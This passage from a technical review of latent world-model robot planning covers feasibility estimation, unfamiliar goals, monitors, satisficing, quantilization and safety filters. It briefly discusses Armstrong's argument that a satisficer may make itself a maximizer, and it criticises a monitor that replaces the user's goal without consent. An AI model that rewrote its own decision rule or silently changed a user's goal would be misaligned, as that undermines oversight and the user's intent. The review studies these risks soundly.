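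### The feasibility evaluator

Zhao and colleagues designed their evaluator to learn from such cases. It attaches to an existing agent without changing the agent's networks. For a given state and target, it outputs a probability for each possible arrival time from 1 to T steps. The last entry also includes the probability of arriving later or never. Adding up the first τ entries gives the probability that the agent arrives within τ steps.

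Training uses single steps from s to s′. If s′ satisfies the target, the arrival time from s is 1. If the episode ends at s′ without success, the arrival time is infinite. Otherwise, it is one step more than the evaluator's current estimate from s′, so the distribution shifts one place to the right.

Suppose T is 4 and the evaluator starts with the same even guess for every state. If the target is impossible and no episode ends, repeated updates change the guess as follows:

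| Probability of arrival after | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps or more, or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After one round | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| After two rounds | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| After three rounds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No update puts probability back into the early entries for an unreachable target, because no step ever reaches it. If the target is feasible, some recorded step reaches it, and later updates carry that information back to earlier states. The evaluator doesn't have to represent infinity because it has an entry for "never", although that entry also includes targets that are reached slowly.

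This works only for targets that appear in training, so Zhao and colleagues draw them from three sources. Half come from the same episode as the state, and a quarter come from other episodes of the same task. For example, a state in which the player has only the sword may be paired with a target from another episode in which the player had only the shield. The last quarter come from the agent's own target generator, which exposes the evaluator to states that don't exist.

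RC-aux also pairs states from different episodes, but it labels all such pairs unreachable. Zhao and colleagues' update rule instead derives feasibility from recorded steps, so the evaluator can learn that a target is feasible if pieces of several episodes form a route to it.

They tested the evaluator in small grid worlds, where they could compute the true arrival times. In the sword-and-shield game, about 3 percent of generated targets were states that don't exist, and about 5 percent were real states that the agent could no longer reach. Skipper, an agent that plans through generated intermediate targets, already estimated feasibility. Adding the evaluator made its estimates much more accurate for both kinds of target. Skipper then chose infeasible targets significantly less often and succeeded more often on new tasks. The paper shows these results as curves averaged over 20 training runs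 and doesn't give a percentage for the drop in infeasible choices.

The results were similar for LEAP, an agent that plans a whole chain of intermediate targets and can fail if one of them is impossible. In a version of the game where all infeasible targets were nonexistent states, LEAP chose far fewer of these targets with the evaluator than without it. As expected, generated training targets helped most against nonexistent states, and training targets from other episodes helped most against states that were no longer reachable.

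### Ranking moves and rejecting goals

A planner only ranks its candidates, so it would choose the same plan if the network doubled all its estimates of temporal distance. But a rule that rejects goals more than 50 steps away would then reject feasible goals 30 steps away, because their estimates would be 60.

Li and colleagues' temporal cost shows this difference. Figures in their appendix imply that its average estimate of the distance from the end of a randomly sampled plan to the goal was between 77 and 80 steps. The goals were at most 205 pixels from the start along the shortest path, or about 35 steps at the average speed in the recordings. Random plans may end somewhat farther from the goal than they start, but the estimates still look much too high. The planner reached nearly all these goals within 50 steps, so a cutoff of 50 on the estimates would probably have rejected many of them.

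The labels are part of the reason. They measure how long the recorded agent took, which may be much longer than necessary. Across all pairs, the rank correlation between elapsed time and true path length was 0.88, but among pairs 76 to 100 steps apart it was only 0.20. The longest episode had 101 frames, and both states in each pair came from the same episode, so the training data contained no label above 100 and no pair without a route between its states.

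RC-aux has a more suitable output because it estimates a probability for a stated budget. But that probability reflects how often similar pairs are labeled positive in the training data, which can be lower than how often the agent could reach the target. Suppose that among 100 similar pairs, 20 come from the same episode with a sufficient budget and are labeled positive, while 80 come from different episodes and are labeled negative. The correct output for the training data is 0.2, even if the agent could have reached the target in all 100 cases, and a threshold of 0.5 would reject every pair. *Predictive but Not Plannable* describes its negative labels as evidence about the data, not proof that a goal is unreachable.

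Zhao and colleagues come closest to a working rejection rule. They attached their evaluator to Dyna, an agent that trains partly on imagined steps, and discarded any imagined next state with less than a 5 percent estimated chance of being reachable in one step. This significantly improved Dyna's performance in both grid worlds. A mistaken rejection does little harm there because the agent only skips one training update, whereas a household robot that wrongly rejects a goal leaves a task undone.

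The other experiments show limits that matter more for whole tasks. With T = 16, the evaluator's last entry covers both a target 20 steps away and an impossible one. A larger T would raise this boundary, but training would need more rounds of updates to push an impossible target's probability into the last entry. In the main experiments, the agent could also start from any nonterminal state during training, which gives much better coverage than most robot recordings.

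To use the evaluator on images, someone would also have to define when the robot has reached its goal. In the grid worlds, comparing states is enough. A latent planner would need a tolerance on embedding distance or a separate detector, but a tolerance on the whole embedding would bring back the errors from arm poses and camera positions. Zhao and colleagues designed such a test for DreamerV2, an agent with a learned world model, but lacked the computing power to obtain results.

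A rejection rule must be more accurate when impossible goals are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 goals are impossible, and a rule catches 95 percent of these but rejects 5 percent of the feasible ones. It would reject 9 or 10 impossible goals and about 50 feasible ones, so about five out of six rejections would be wrong.

These two error rates have not been published for any of the repaired latent planners, whose benchmarks contain only feasible goals. Their estimates improve the choice of moves, but there is no evidence yet that they are calibrated well enough to reject a goal. A simple test in TwoRoom would be to close the doorway in half the episodes, keep the start and goal positions the same, and measure how often the estimate distinguishes episodes with an open doorway from those with a closed one before the agent moves.

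## Goals outside the training data

A user's photograph may show an object or an arrangement that appears in none of the training recordings. The networks still produce outputs for it, but these can be wrong in several ways. An encoder may place the picture near the wrong familiar states, so that the planner pursues a different goal from the one requested and may reach it with almost no residual distance. A value function may rate some state too highly, causing the agent to stop there. A goal-conditioned policy may return the action it learned for a different goal.

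A policy learns from recordings which actions to output, so when it fails, it tends to do something similar to what was recorded. A planner searches for any action sequence that lowers its score, including sequences that aren't in the recordings.

### Policies that repeat a habit

The clearest evidence that robots repeat trained movements when the goal changes comes from vision-language-action policies, which convert a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy trained to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. With the bottle gone, the arm still reached for its usual position and grasped at the air. It also made nearly the same movements as usual when the instruction was a string of random letters.

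Changing the object named in the instruction often doesn't change what the policy does. In nearly all the cases that *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) examines, the policy carried out the original action on the original object. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports that a policy for placing fruit on a plate reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes after the instruction named another. When the experimenters kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of two objects, the policy grasped the correct one in only 3 of 18 episodes.

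*Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026) offers an explanation for why a policy can ignore a new instruction. Each training demonstration has a single instruction, and once the arm is moving, the images show which task is under way, so the policy can predict the next action without the instruction. One such policy followed every instruction change made at the start, but only 12 of 48 changes to a different object made after 20 steps, and 1 of 48 made after 60 steps.

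A world model doesn't automatically prevent this. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) tested two ordinary policies and two "world-action models", and they mostly kept the original target too. A new object can also make a policy replay the movements of another memorized task, as happened in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026).

A latent planner scores every candidate against the goal at every replanning step, so changing the goal should change the ranking. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) tested this with goals in words, which a small network translates for the planner. The planner followed the named zone when it swapped places with a decoy, and its performance declined only gradually with unfamiliar nouns. It succeeded in 84 percent of navigation trials with goals in words, compared with 100 percent with a goal image. These tests required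 repairing the world model first, because LeWM's encoder had recorded almost nothing about the small objects in these scenes, and planning with it succeeded in under 1 percent of trials.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared learned policies with latent planning in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. Learned policies did best with plenty of good data, while latent planning generalized better to new layouts.

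Either kind of failure can be unsafe. A robot that repeats a habitual movement may close its hand on air and do no damage, but the same movement could hit something that now stands in its path. The planner has the advantage of responding to the goal, but this also means an impossible goal can lead it to behave in ways that appear in no demonstration.

### Training policies for unseen goals

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of policies trained only on recordings. Its first experiment used a point moving on a plane. The recordings covered mainly the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals lay all around that circle and another of radius 20. The best policy is to move toward the goal, so an agent that learned this could reach every test goal.

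Plain imitation generalized well from clean expert recordings but copied the noise in poorer ones. Pessimistic offline reinforcement learning, which gives low values to actions missing from the data, kept the agent in the upper half when the expert data were clean. Weighted imitation did well on every dataset. It also copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those a value function rates as better than average for the goal.

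The main benchmark has 26 tasks for a simulated arm or hand, with target positions as goals. Nine tasks use goals like those in the training recordings, and the other 17 do not. For example, the recordings may show a box only on the right side of the table, while the test goal is on the left.

| Average success (%) | Familiar, 9 tasks | Unfamiliar, 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, their weighted imitation method | 90.3 | 67.9 |
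| WGCSL, weighted imitation | 88.1 | 62.1 |
| CQL+HER, pessimistic | 68.7 | 46.5 |
| GoFAR, weighted imitation | 83.3 | 40.5 |
| Plain imitation | 59.5 | 21.7 |

The averages also support weighted imitation, but less clearly than the circle does. GoFAR did worse on unfamiliar goals than the pessimistic method, CQL+HER. CQL+HER kept 68 percent of its familiar-goal success on the unfamiliar tasks, almost the same share as WGCSL's 70 percent, so much of its deficit was already present on familiar goals.

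The theory behind GOAT bounds how far a policy falls short of an ideal expert. With probability at least 1 − δ,

shortfall ≤ 2R_max / (1 − γ)² × [imitation error + expert gap + shift + √((log 2|Π| + log(1/δ)) / 2m)]

Here R_max is the largest reward, γ the discount, m the number of samples and |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from. The expert gap is the difference between the ideal expert and the weighted recordings used in its place, and the shift is the difference between training and test situations. The terms suggest three techniques: weighting recordings by quality narrows the expert gap, relabeling recorded states as goals increases m, and giving more weight to rare state-goal combinations reduces the worst possible shift. GOAT identifies these combinations by how much several value networks disagree.

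The bound is numerically weak. With γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, its leading factor is 20,000, while the shortfall can never exceed 100. The bound is also uninformative for impossible goals. Because the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every policy, including the ideal expert, scores 0 on an impossible goal, so the shortfall is zero regardless of what the robot does to the room.

Later work extends the range of goals in other ways. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, use a model that directly predicts possible future states, and train imitation policies to reach them. This significantly improved success on tasks that require combining pieces of different recordings. Myers and Ji (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study goals that are unfamiliar only because they are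 far away. They link success on these goals to planning invariance, which means that the policy chooses the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way to it. They prove that policies with this property are possible under some assumptions. The stalled planner on the parabola lacks this property because it moves when given a nearby target but stays put when given the final one.

### False peaks in learned values

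A value function can also mislead an agent that maximizes it. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, studied value functions learned from about two hours' worth of exploration per environment. They define a kind of false peak, a state s* that satisfies

highest value anywhere > V(s*) > highest value of any other state reachable in one step

An agent that always moves to the best neighboring state will stay at the peak s* if it can, even though it hasn't reached the goal. In a large maze, one such peak trapped the agent in a corner. The depth of a peak is the largest number of steps within which the agent can't reach a state with a higher value.

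Bagatella and Martius prove that the optimal value function has no false peaks. If the goal is reachable, some next state must be closer to success and so have a higher value. If the goal is unreachable, the correct value is zero at the current state and at every state the agent can reach from there. Any false peaks in a learned value function are therefore learning errors, whereas even an exactly measured latent distance can have a minimum in a dead end.

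Planning helps escape shallow peaks in the value. With an exact model and exact search, a planner with horizon H fails to escape a peak of depth k if H ≤ k. If H exceeds the depth of the deepest peak, the planner always finds a higher value. A policy trained to maximize the value behaves like a planner with H = 1, so it can get stuck at any peak.

To handle deep peaks, Bagatella and Martius build a graph of recorded states plus the current state and the goal. They weight each link by the learned value of getting from one state to the other. They discard links with low values, because these represent long distances for which the estimates are unreliable, and multiply the remaining values along a route. The product replaces the network's direct estimate for the whole distance. For example, a route of three links worth 0.9 each has a value of 0.73. In the large maze and in a task that requires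 pressing buttons in order, planning alone wasn't enough, and adding the graph raised success considerably.

However, the graph wouldn't reveal that a goal is impossible, because the method sets the cutoff as high as it can while still leaving a route from the agent to the goal. If no good route exists, the cutoff drops until a bad link completes a route. The value of that weakest link might be a useful warning, but the planner doesn't use it that way.

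Graph Anchors, by Sakib and colleagues, is a recent counterpart for a frozen LeWM and uses latent distance instead of a learned value. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* corrects the cost itself by fitting a small adapter to a frozen encoder's embeddings, so that distances between them guide the planner better. In a room divided by a wall, the adapted cost agreed closely with shortest-path length even after the wall and doorway moved to positions absent from training. This is encouraging for new layouts, but the goals were still reachable.

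### What networks return for unfamiliar inputs

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that networks' predictions moved toward a constant, rather than becoming arbitrary, as inputs got further from the training data. They observed this across eight datasets of images and text. The constant was usually close to the best single prediction possible without seeing the input.

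The proposed explanation is that unfamiliar inputs match the network's weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer and the biases, which don't depend on the input, dominate the output. The pattern broke down in some cases, including adversarial inputs. This matters for planners because their search can produce such inputs.

Whether the constant is a cautious answer depends on what the network learned to predict. In one experiment, an agent labeled images from ten classes, with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Without looking at the image, any label has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so abstaining is better. A network trained to predict these rewards abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while one trained to name the class almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct class.

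Kang and colleagues leave imitation and value learning to future work, but the same reasoning suggests that a policy trained by regression on recorded actions would respond to an unfamiliar goal with the average recorded movement, which isn't the same as standing still. A network trained to predict the number of steps between two frames of one episode would revert to a typical number, and so treat the goal as reachable. If most of its training pairs were labeled "unreachable", it would revert to that label instead.

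Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that the outputs of infinitely wide networks can grow without limit far from the training data, and that a single layer normalization, which rescales the signal inside the network, keeps them bounded. In their small tests, networks without layer normalization continued the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with it leveled off. Transformers such as LeWM's predictor normally contain these layers. A bounded output can still be wrong, though, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than an extreme value.

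### Unseen shapes and visual noise

In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) tested latent planners in changed scenes. They trained a model on Push-T with four block shapes, then tested it on three others. Success fell substantially when the model stayed frozen, although every goal came from a recorded push of a block with the same shape and was only 25 steps away.

AdaJEPA keeps training its model during the task. The planner executes five actions, compares the predicted embedding with the observed one, adjusts a few layers with a single gradient step and plans again. This nearly doubled the success rate on the unseen shapes and took at most 0.03 seconds per replanning step in the timed setups. In mazes with unseen layouts, the success rate of gradient planning rose from 53 to 66 percent, and to 79 percent when the update changed the predictor's first layer instead of its last.

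The updates also suggest which network was at fault. For new shapes, adjusting the predictor alone worked as well as adjusting both the predictor and the encoder, so the encoder apparently represented those shapes well enough. For visual changes and new mazes, adjusting only the predictor was less effective. The full method worked well for blur, noise and dim light. It helped less when the movable block or the fixed marker was recolored red, probably because the model uses color to tell them apart.

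When Wang and colleagues decoded the adapted model's predictions into pictures, an unseen object often appeared as a similar familiar shape, and a red block as a gray one. The pictures don't show whether the encoder placed the unfamiliar object among familiar ones or the decoder substituted a familiar object because it had only learned to draw those. An encoding error may matter less in these tests than elsewhere, because the live and goal images contain the same unfamiliar shape and the error may cancel when they are compared. It would not cancel if only the goal image were unfamiliar.

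With an impossible goal, AdaJEPA would still help correct the model's prediction that a wall will give way. But it learns only from transitions that happened, and it doesn't use repeated failure to decide when to abandon the goal.

### Where the signs of novelty get lost

A planner could at least detect when an image is unlike its training data. In *ATLAS*, Fang, Yao and Cheng (2026) found that LeWM's encoder contains this information but mostly loses it before planning starts. They scored an image's novelty by its average distance to the 50 nearest of 1,500 training images, computed the score at several stages of the network, and checked how well it separated failed runs from successful ones.

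| AUROC for predicting failure | Push-T | TwoRoom | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM, true simulator state | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, patch features inside the encoder | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| LeWM, embedding used for planning | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| ATLAS, embedding used for planning | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

LeWM's training spreads its embeddings into a bell-shaped cloud to prevent collapse, but this doesn't determine which states end up near each other. ATLAS uses a different spreading term and adds a penalty

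(1/N²) Σ (d_Z(i, j) − d_P(i, j))²

where d_Z is the distance between images i and j in the planning embedding and d_P the distance between their patch features, both rescaled to the same average. Images that look far apart to the encoder therefore stay far apart for the planner.

Fang and colleagues split the test episodes into a more familiar half and a less familiar half. On TwoRoom, their method raised success from 41 to 61 percent in the less familiar half and from 75 to 87 percent in the more familiar half. The gains on Push-T and Cube were small. On TwoRoom, the new spreading term alone did as well as the full method, so recovering the novelty signal may not be what helped. DINO-WM solved 98 percent of the TwoRoom episodes in each half, so unusual routes aren't necessarily hard.

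The AUROC figures come from images in the last three steps of each run. They show that failed runs tend to end in unusual places, which is less useful than a warning about the goal image before the robot moves.

### A monitor that substitutes a closer goal

Walker, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2026), in *Behavioral Monitoring of JEPA World Models with Jacobian Centroids*, built a monitor for LeWM that does act in advance. For a part g of the network and an input x, they compute the centroid

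c = J(x)ᵀ 1

where J(x) is the table of how strongly each output responds to each input, and 1 is a vector of ones. Each entry of c is the change in the sum of all outputs when one input entry rises slightly. The centroid therefore describes what that part of the network is sensitive to, which its ordinary output doesn't reveal.

The monitor compares centroids by the angle between them, separately for the encoder and the predictor, to find cases where the encoder represents the goal properly but the predictor's sensitivity doesn't line up with the plan. It flags an episode if the predictor's similarity is below a threshold at the first planning call. The threshold comes from episodes with goals 25 steps away, where the false-alarm rate was zero on Push-T and 1 percent on TwoRoom.

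Walker and his coauthors use "out-of-distribution" to mean goals 75 steps away. The goal images are ordinary, and a recorded episode reached each one. For flagged episodes, the researchers substituted a goal 50 steps away.

| | Push-T | TwoRoom |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the monitor | 18.8% | 34.8% |
| Flagged episodes | 72 of 250 (29%) | 125 of 250 (50%) |
| Flagged episodes: success at the original goal | 0% | 3.8% |
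| Flagged episodes: success at the closer goal | 26.4% | 29.6% |
| Combined success with the monitor | 26.4% | 48.0% |
| Combined success, same number redirected at random | 22.8% | 38.4% |

The centroid signals predict failure impressively well, particularly on Push-T, but it isn't clear that centroids are essential. On the 75-step Push-T goals, the best centroid signal separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.96, while the predicted remaining distance to the goal reached 0.95. That distance was less informative on the 25-step goals, with an AUROC of 0.78.

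The combined success rate counts an episode as solved when the agent reaches the substitute goal, so it doesn't measure success at the original goal. On Push-T, success at the original goal stays at 18.8 percent with the monitor, because all 72 flagged episodes would have failed anyway. On TwoRoom, the monitor lowers this rate to about 33 percent, because a few of the flagged episodes would have succeeded without it.

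Using a closer goal as a waypoint is harmless if the planner then continues to the real goal, and it may help, as nearby targets did with stalled planners. But replacing the real goal with the closer one changes the task without the user's consent. Suppose the user wants a cup moved from the counter to a shelf, and the closer goal image shows the gripper holding the cup halfway there. A robot that stops at that point would reach the new goal but leave the cup in midair, which may be worse than not starting. The user would at least need to know which goal the robot was using.

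The substitute also needs a source, which in a benchmark can be an earlier frame of the same recording. A household photograph comes without a recording of how to reach the state it shows, and no such recording exists for an impossible goal.

### Why a novelty detector is not a feasibility detector

A novel goal, meaning one outside the training data, may be feasible or infeasible, and so may a familiar one, because feasibility depends on what the robot can do from its current state.

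| | Feasible | Infeasible |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A block pose that a recorded episode reached | The salad dressing after someone has removed it |
| **Unfamiliar** | A square block for a model trained on other shapes | An edited photograph of a cup hanging in midair |

A detector that uses only the goal image can't identify when a familiar goal has become infeasible. The photograph of the puck on the table gets the same novelty score before and after the sweep, so no threshold can separate the two situations.

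Rejecting every unfamiliar goal would also have a drawback, because some of those goals are reachable. GOAT reached 68 percent of the goals in Yang and colleagues' unfamiliar tasks, and a strict novelty filter would have rejected all of them.

A detector could score the current state and the goal as a pair. It would then flag the puck photograph if no recording led from an empty table to one with a puck on it. But a pair that nobody recorded may still be reachable. In the pushing benchmark, no recording paired a box on the right of the table with a goal on the left, yet GOAT moved the box to the goal in 69 percent of trials.

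## Minimizing, satisficing and refusing

The latent planners described so far execute whichever plan their search rates best, even if that plan is poor. Other decision rules would let a robot settle for a good-enough result, stay put or decline the goal. Separate safety systems can override a dangerous action without changing the planner.

### Four rules and a missing shelf

In the example of the mug and the missing shelf, the shelf's absence added the same amount to every plan's cost. That amount matters once a threshold applies to the whole cost. Suppose it is 3, and let w, the weight on disturbing other objects, be 1:

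| Plan | Cost with the shelf gone | Cost with the shelf in place |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 9 | 6 |
| Pose the arm, leave the mug | 4 | 1 |
| Stack the mug on other objects | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Put the mug on the shelf | impossible | 0 |

A minimizer puts the mug on the shelf if it can and otherwise builds the stack.

A satisficer stops at the first state whose distance to the goal is within a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and the shelf in place, only states with the mug on the shelf qualify. With the shelf gone, the residual distance is 3.25, so no state qualifies and the planner keeps searching. If it executes the best plan it has found so far, it stacks the mug just as a minimizer would. The same happens with any threshold below 3.25.

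With a threshold of 5, the robot can stop either with its arm in the pictured pose and the mug still on the table, or at the stack, depending on which plan it finds first. But this threshold would let the robot leave the mug on the table even when the shelf is there. The threshold must be below 1 to prevent this, and the robot can't meet a threshold below 3.25 when the shelf is gone.

A third rule executes the best plan only if its predicted gain over the null action exceeds a margin. The missing shelf cancels out of this difference. Stacking the mug gains 9 − 3.25 = 5.75, and putting it on the shelf, when there is one, gains 6. Only a margin between 5.75 and 6 blocks the stack and allows the real task, because most of each gain comes from moving the arm. A designer could let the robot pose its arm first and apply the margin only to plans that then move objects. The gains would then be 0.75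 and 1, so a margin of 0.8 would work, but a margin of 1.2 would also block the real task.

Margins are more useful against prediction errors. In the earlier example, where every plan had a true cost of at least 1, the best of 9,000 candidates had a predicted cost of about 0.24, a predicted gain of 0.76. A margin of 0.8 would keep that robot still about three times in four with 9,000 candidates but only about one time in three with 36,000, so the margin has to grow with the number of candidates. Replanning also gives the errors more chances to exceed the margin.

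Expressing the gain as a ratio makes it depend on the constant again. DUET-DINO's cost is such a ratio. In the earlier example, a goal image from the wrong camera raised it from 0.5 to 0.9 for the same plan, so a rule that required a ratio below 0.8 would block a useful plan because of the camera.

Under the fourth rule, the planner rejects the goal before the robot moves. This requires a feasibility estimate, such as the one from Zhao and colleagues' evaluator. If the estimate is right, the robot moves neither its arm nor the mug.

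### Aspiration levels that nothing meets

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing as a theory of how people decide with limited resources. In this theory, people compare options with an aspiration level and stop searching when one meets it. In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026) study what a satisficing agent does when no option meets its aspiration level.

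Their agent chooses repeatedly among options that pay 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. It gives option i the value

I_i = ρ_i (r̄_i − S)

where ρ_i is the share of past choices that went to the option, r̄_i its average reward so far and S the aspiration level. The agent always picks the highest value. If an option's average is above S, choosing it often raises its value, so the agent settles on it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative, and an option with few trials has a value closer to zero.

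Suppose S is 1. Option A has averaged 0.8 over 90 trials and option B has averaged 0.2 over 10. Their values are 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18 and 0.1 × (−0.8) = −0.08, so the agent chooses B. If the averages stay the same, it will keep choosing B about one time in five, even as the evidence that A is better grows.

Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options each. With the aspiration fixed at 1, exploration never settled, and the loss compared with always choosing the best option grew at a steady rate. As evidence accumulated, a second version lowered its aspiration toward the best average it had observed, and it lost less.

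The agent also returns to options it has given up. Adding S to the value, which doesn't change the ranking, turns it into an estimate of the option's reward:

q_i = (1 − ρ_i) S + ρ_i r̄_i

The estimate for an abandoned option drifts toward the aspiration level, S, as the option's share of trials shrinks. In one simulation with S at 0.6, the estimate for an option that gave a reward 20 percent of the time rose back to 0.6 after the agent stopped choosing it. A robot that used this rule would eventually rate a failed plan as promising again.

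These simulated agents lose only reward when they explore, whereas a robot explores by moving things. Lowering the aspiration level would end the search but wouldn't make the result safer. In the mug example, if the level falls until some state meets it, it stops at 3.25 and the robot builds the stack. Latent planners don't use this value rule, though. A latent planner with an unmet threshold would probably keep executing its lowest-cost plan, and might stall.

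Stuart Armstrong has argued that satisficers may become maximizers. A satisficer has no preference among the plans that meet its threshold, and one such plan may be to turn itself into a maximizer, since a maximizer is likely to meet the threshold. If no ordinary plan meets the threshold, becoming a better optimizer may be the only option that could work. The argument applies to agents that can change their own decision rule or build other agents, so it does not apply to the planners in the experiments above, which can only choose movements.

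### Choosing at random among good plans

A quantilizer limits how hard an agent optimizes. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). The announcement gives the example of an agent that maximizes its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution p_D over actions, such as the actions people take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by how well they serve the goal, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these at random. A kept action has probability p_D(a)/q, and all others have probability zero. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, so for any cost c that is never negative,

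expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The designer doesn't need to know what c is. As *When to use quantilization* explains, Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on probabilities serves the goal better.

If one in 10,000 actions in the base distribution breaks something and q is 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 100 chance of breaking something each time it chooses. The bound doesn't depend on the goal, so it holds for impossible goals too. But the risk can add up over repeated choices. If the same rates hold each time, a robot that replans ten times could have up to a 10 percent chance of breaking something.

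The first round of LeWM's search resembles a quantilizer, since executing one of the best 30 of its 300 plans at random would correspond to a q of 0.1. But CEM repeats the selection. If every round kept exactly the best tenth of the previous distribution, a plan could become 10 times as likely after one round, 1,000 times as likely after three, and 10^30 times as likely after 30, which is too large a factor for the bound to be useful.

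Stopping after one round would make the planner safer but much less capable, because the cap limits success as well as harm. If one random plan in a million puts the mug on the shelf, a quantilizer with a q of 0.1 does so at most once in 100,000 attempts.

Demonstrations would be a better base distribution for feasible goals, but they could be dangerous once the shelf is gone. The people in them let go of the mug where the shelf used to be, so a robot that copies them drops it. The bound still holds, but it is relative to demonstrations replayed in the changed room, where most of them break the mug.

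A quantilizer cannot refuse an impossible goal, because it picks from the best fraction of its actions even if all of them are useless.

### Meeting a target in expectation

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that try to meet a target instead of maximizing a quantity. The user chooses some quantities to measure and a set of acceptable values for their totals, called the aspiration set. The agent has to make the expected totals fall inside that set.

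With one quantity, the agent can do this by choosing randomly between actions. If the target is 10 and the two available actions yield 4 and 14, it chooses the second with probability 0.6, since 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10. In longer tasks, the agent first computes which expected totals are attainable from each state. Before each action, it gives the possible actions targets that average out to the current target. After the action, it sets a new target that is attainable from the state it has reached, so an aspiration that is feasible at the start remains feasible.

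Usually, many policies meet the same target, so the agent can choose among them by other criteria. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring actions that keep the outcome predictable, resemble those of a default policy, or avoid states from which the agent could cause great disorder.

The guarantee covers only feasible aspirations. If the aspiration set and the attainable set don't overlap, the algorithm has no valid starting target. A designer could turn the empty overlap into a refusal, which makes it more useful than an argmin. But computing the attainable set requires a finite world with known transition probabilities and no recurring states. A robot with a camera and a learned predictor meets none of these conditions.

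An aspiration can also be feasible on average when no single outcome meets it. Suppose the missing shelf was 120 cm high, and the robot can leave the mug on a table at 80 cm or on top of a cupboard at 160 cm. Choosing each half the time gives an average height of 120 cm. Adding the squared error from 120 cm as another quantity with a target of zero would prevent this, because both outcomes have a squared error of 1,600.

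### Filters that veto dangerous actions

A safety filter sits between the planner and the robot, checking each proposed action and replacing any that would lead to failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter that works on the embeddings of a world model. On their real robot, that model was DINO-WM, so the same kind of filter could be attached to a latent planner.

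They first label recorded images as safe or failed and train a classifier ℓ that is negative for failed states. They then train a second network to estimate

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action a. V is therefore the worst score the robot will pass through if it does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, failure has happened or can no longer be avoided. In one simulated example, two blocks started to tip at step 14 and lay flat at step 28. The classifier reported a failure only at step 28, while V was already negative at step 14.

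The robot executes the proposed action if V at the predicted next state is above a small threshold. Otherwise it executes the action with the highest V.

In simulation, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter raised safe successes from 64 to 80 percent of 50 runs and reduced failures from 36 to 20 percent. On the real arm, the task was to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. A policy that grasped the bag at the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and in three of those 4 it spilled only one sweet. The filter did not make a well-trained policy spill more, as that policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

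The filter's protection depends on its training data. Nakamura and colleagues used 1,300 recordings, including 150 with spills. The filter also worked for bags of the same brand in new colors, but it failed to prevent spills with two kinds of bag from another brand, which were made of stiffer material.

V contains no information about the goal. Suppose the planner plans to sweep a vase off the table because the vase isn't in the goal photograph. Whether or not the goal is feasible, the filter vetoes the sweep if it learned in training that vases fall and break. The filter allows the planner to pose the arm and leave the mug, because that is safe, but it would also allow the robot to keep trying indefinitely. The laptop with the cracked screen is a harder case, since an image-based classifier can't learn to recognize damage that its images don't show.

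### When the filter's own model is wrong

A filter that relies on a world model can miss a danger because of the same prediction errors that mislead the planner. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore also treats any step the model can't predict reliably as a failure. The method trains several small predictors, five in the robot-arm tasks, and measures how much they disagree about the next embedding. The measure subtracts the randomness that each predictor itself predicts, so it rises mainly when the predictors lack data.

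Seo and colleagues set the filter's threshold for this disagreement, ε, by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to control an error rate. In a simulated block task, they take 100 recordings that they didn't use for training and find, for each one, the disagreement value that only 5 percent of its steps exceed. They use the 96th smallest of these 100 values as ε. With a probability of at least 95 percent, a new recording of the same kind will have no more than 5 percent of its steps above ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects unfamiliar situations.

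In that task, the robot must pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. The table gives results from 1,000 starting positions.

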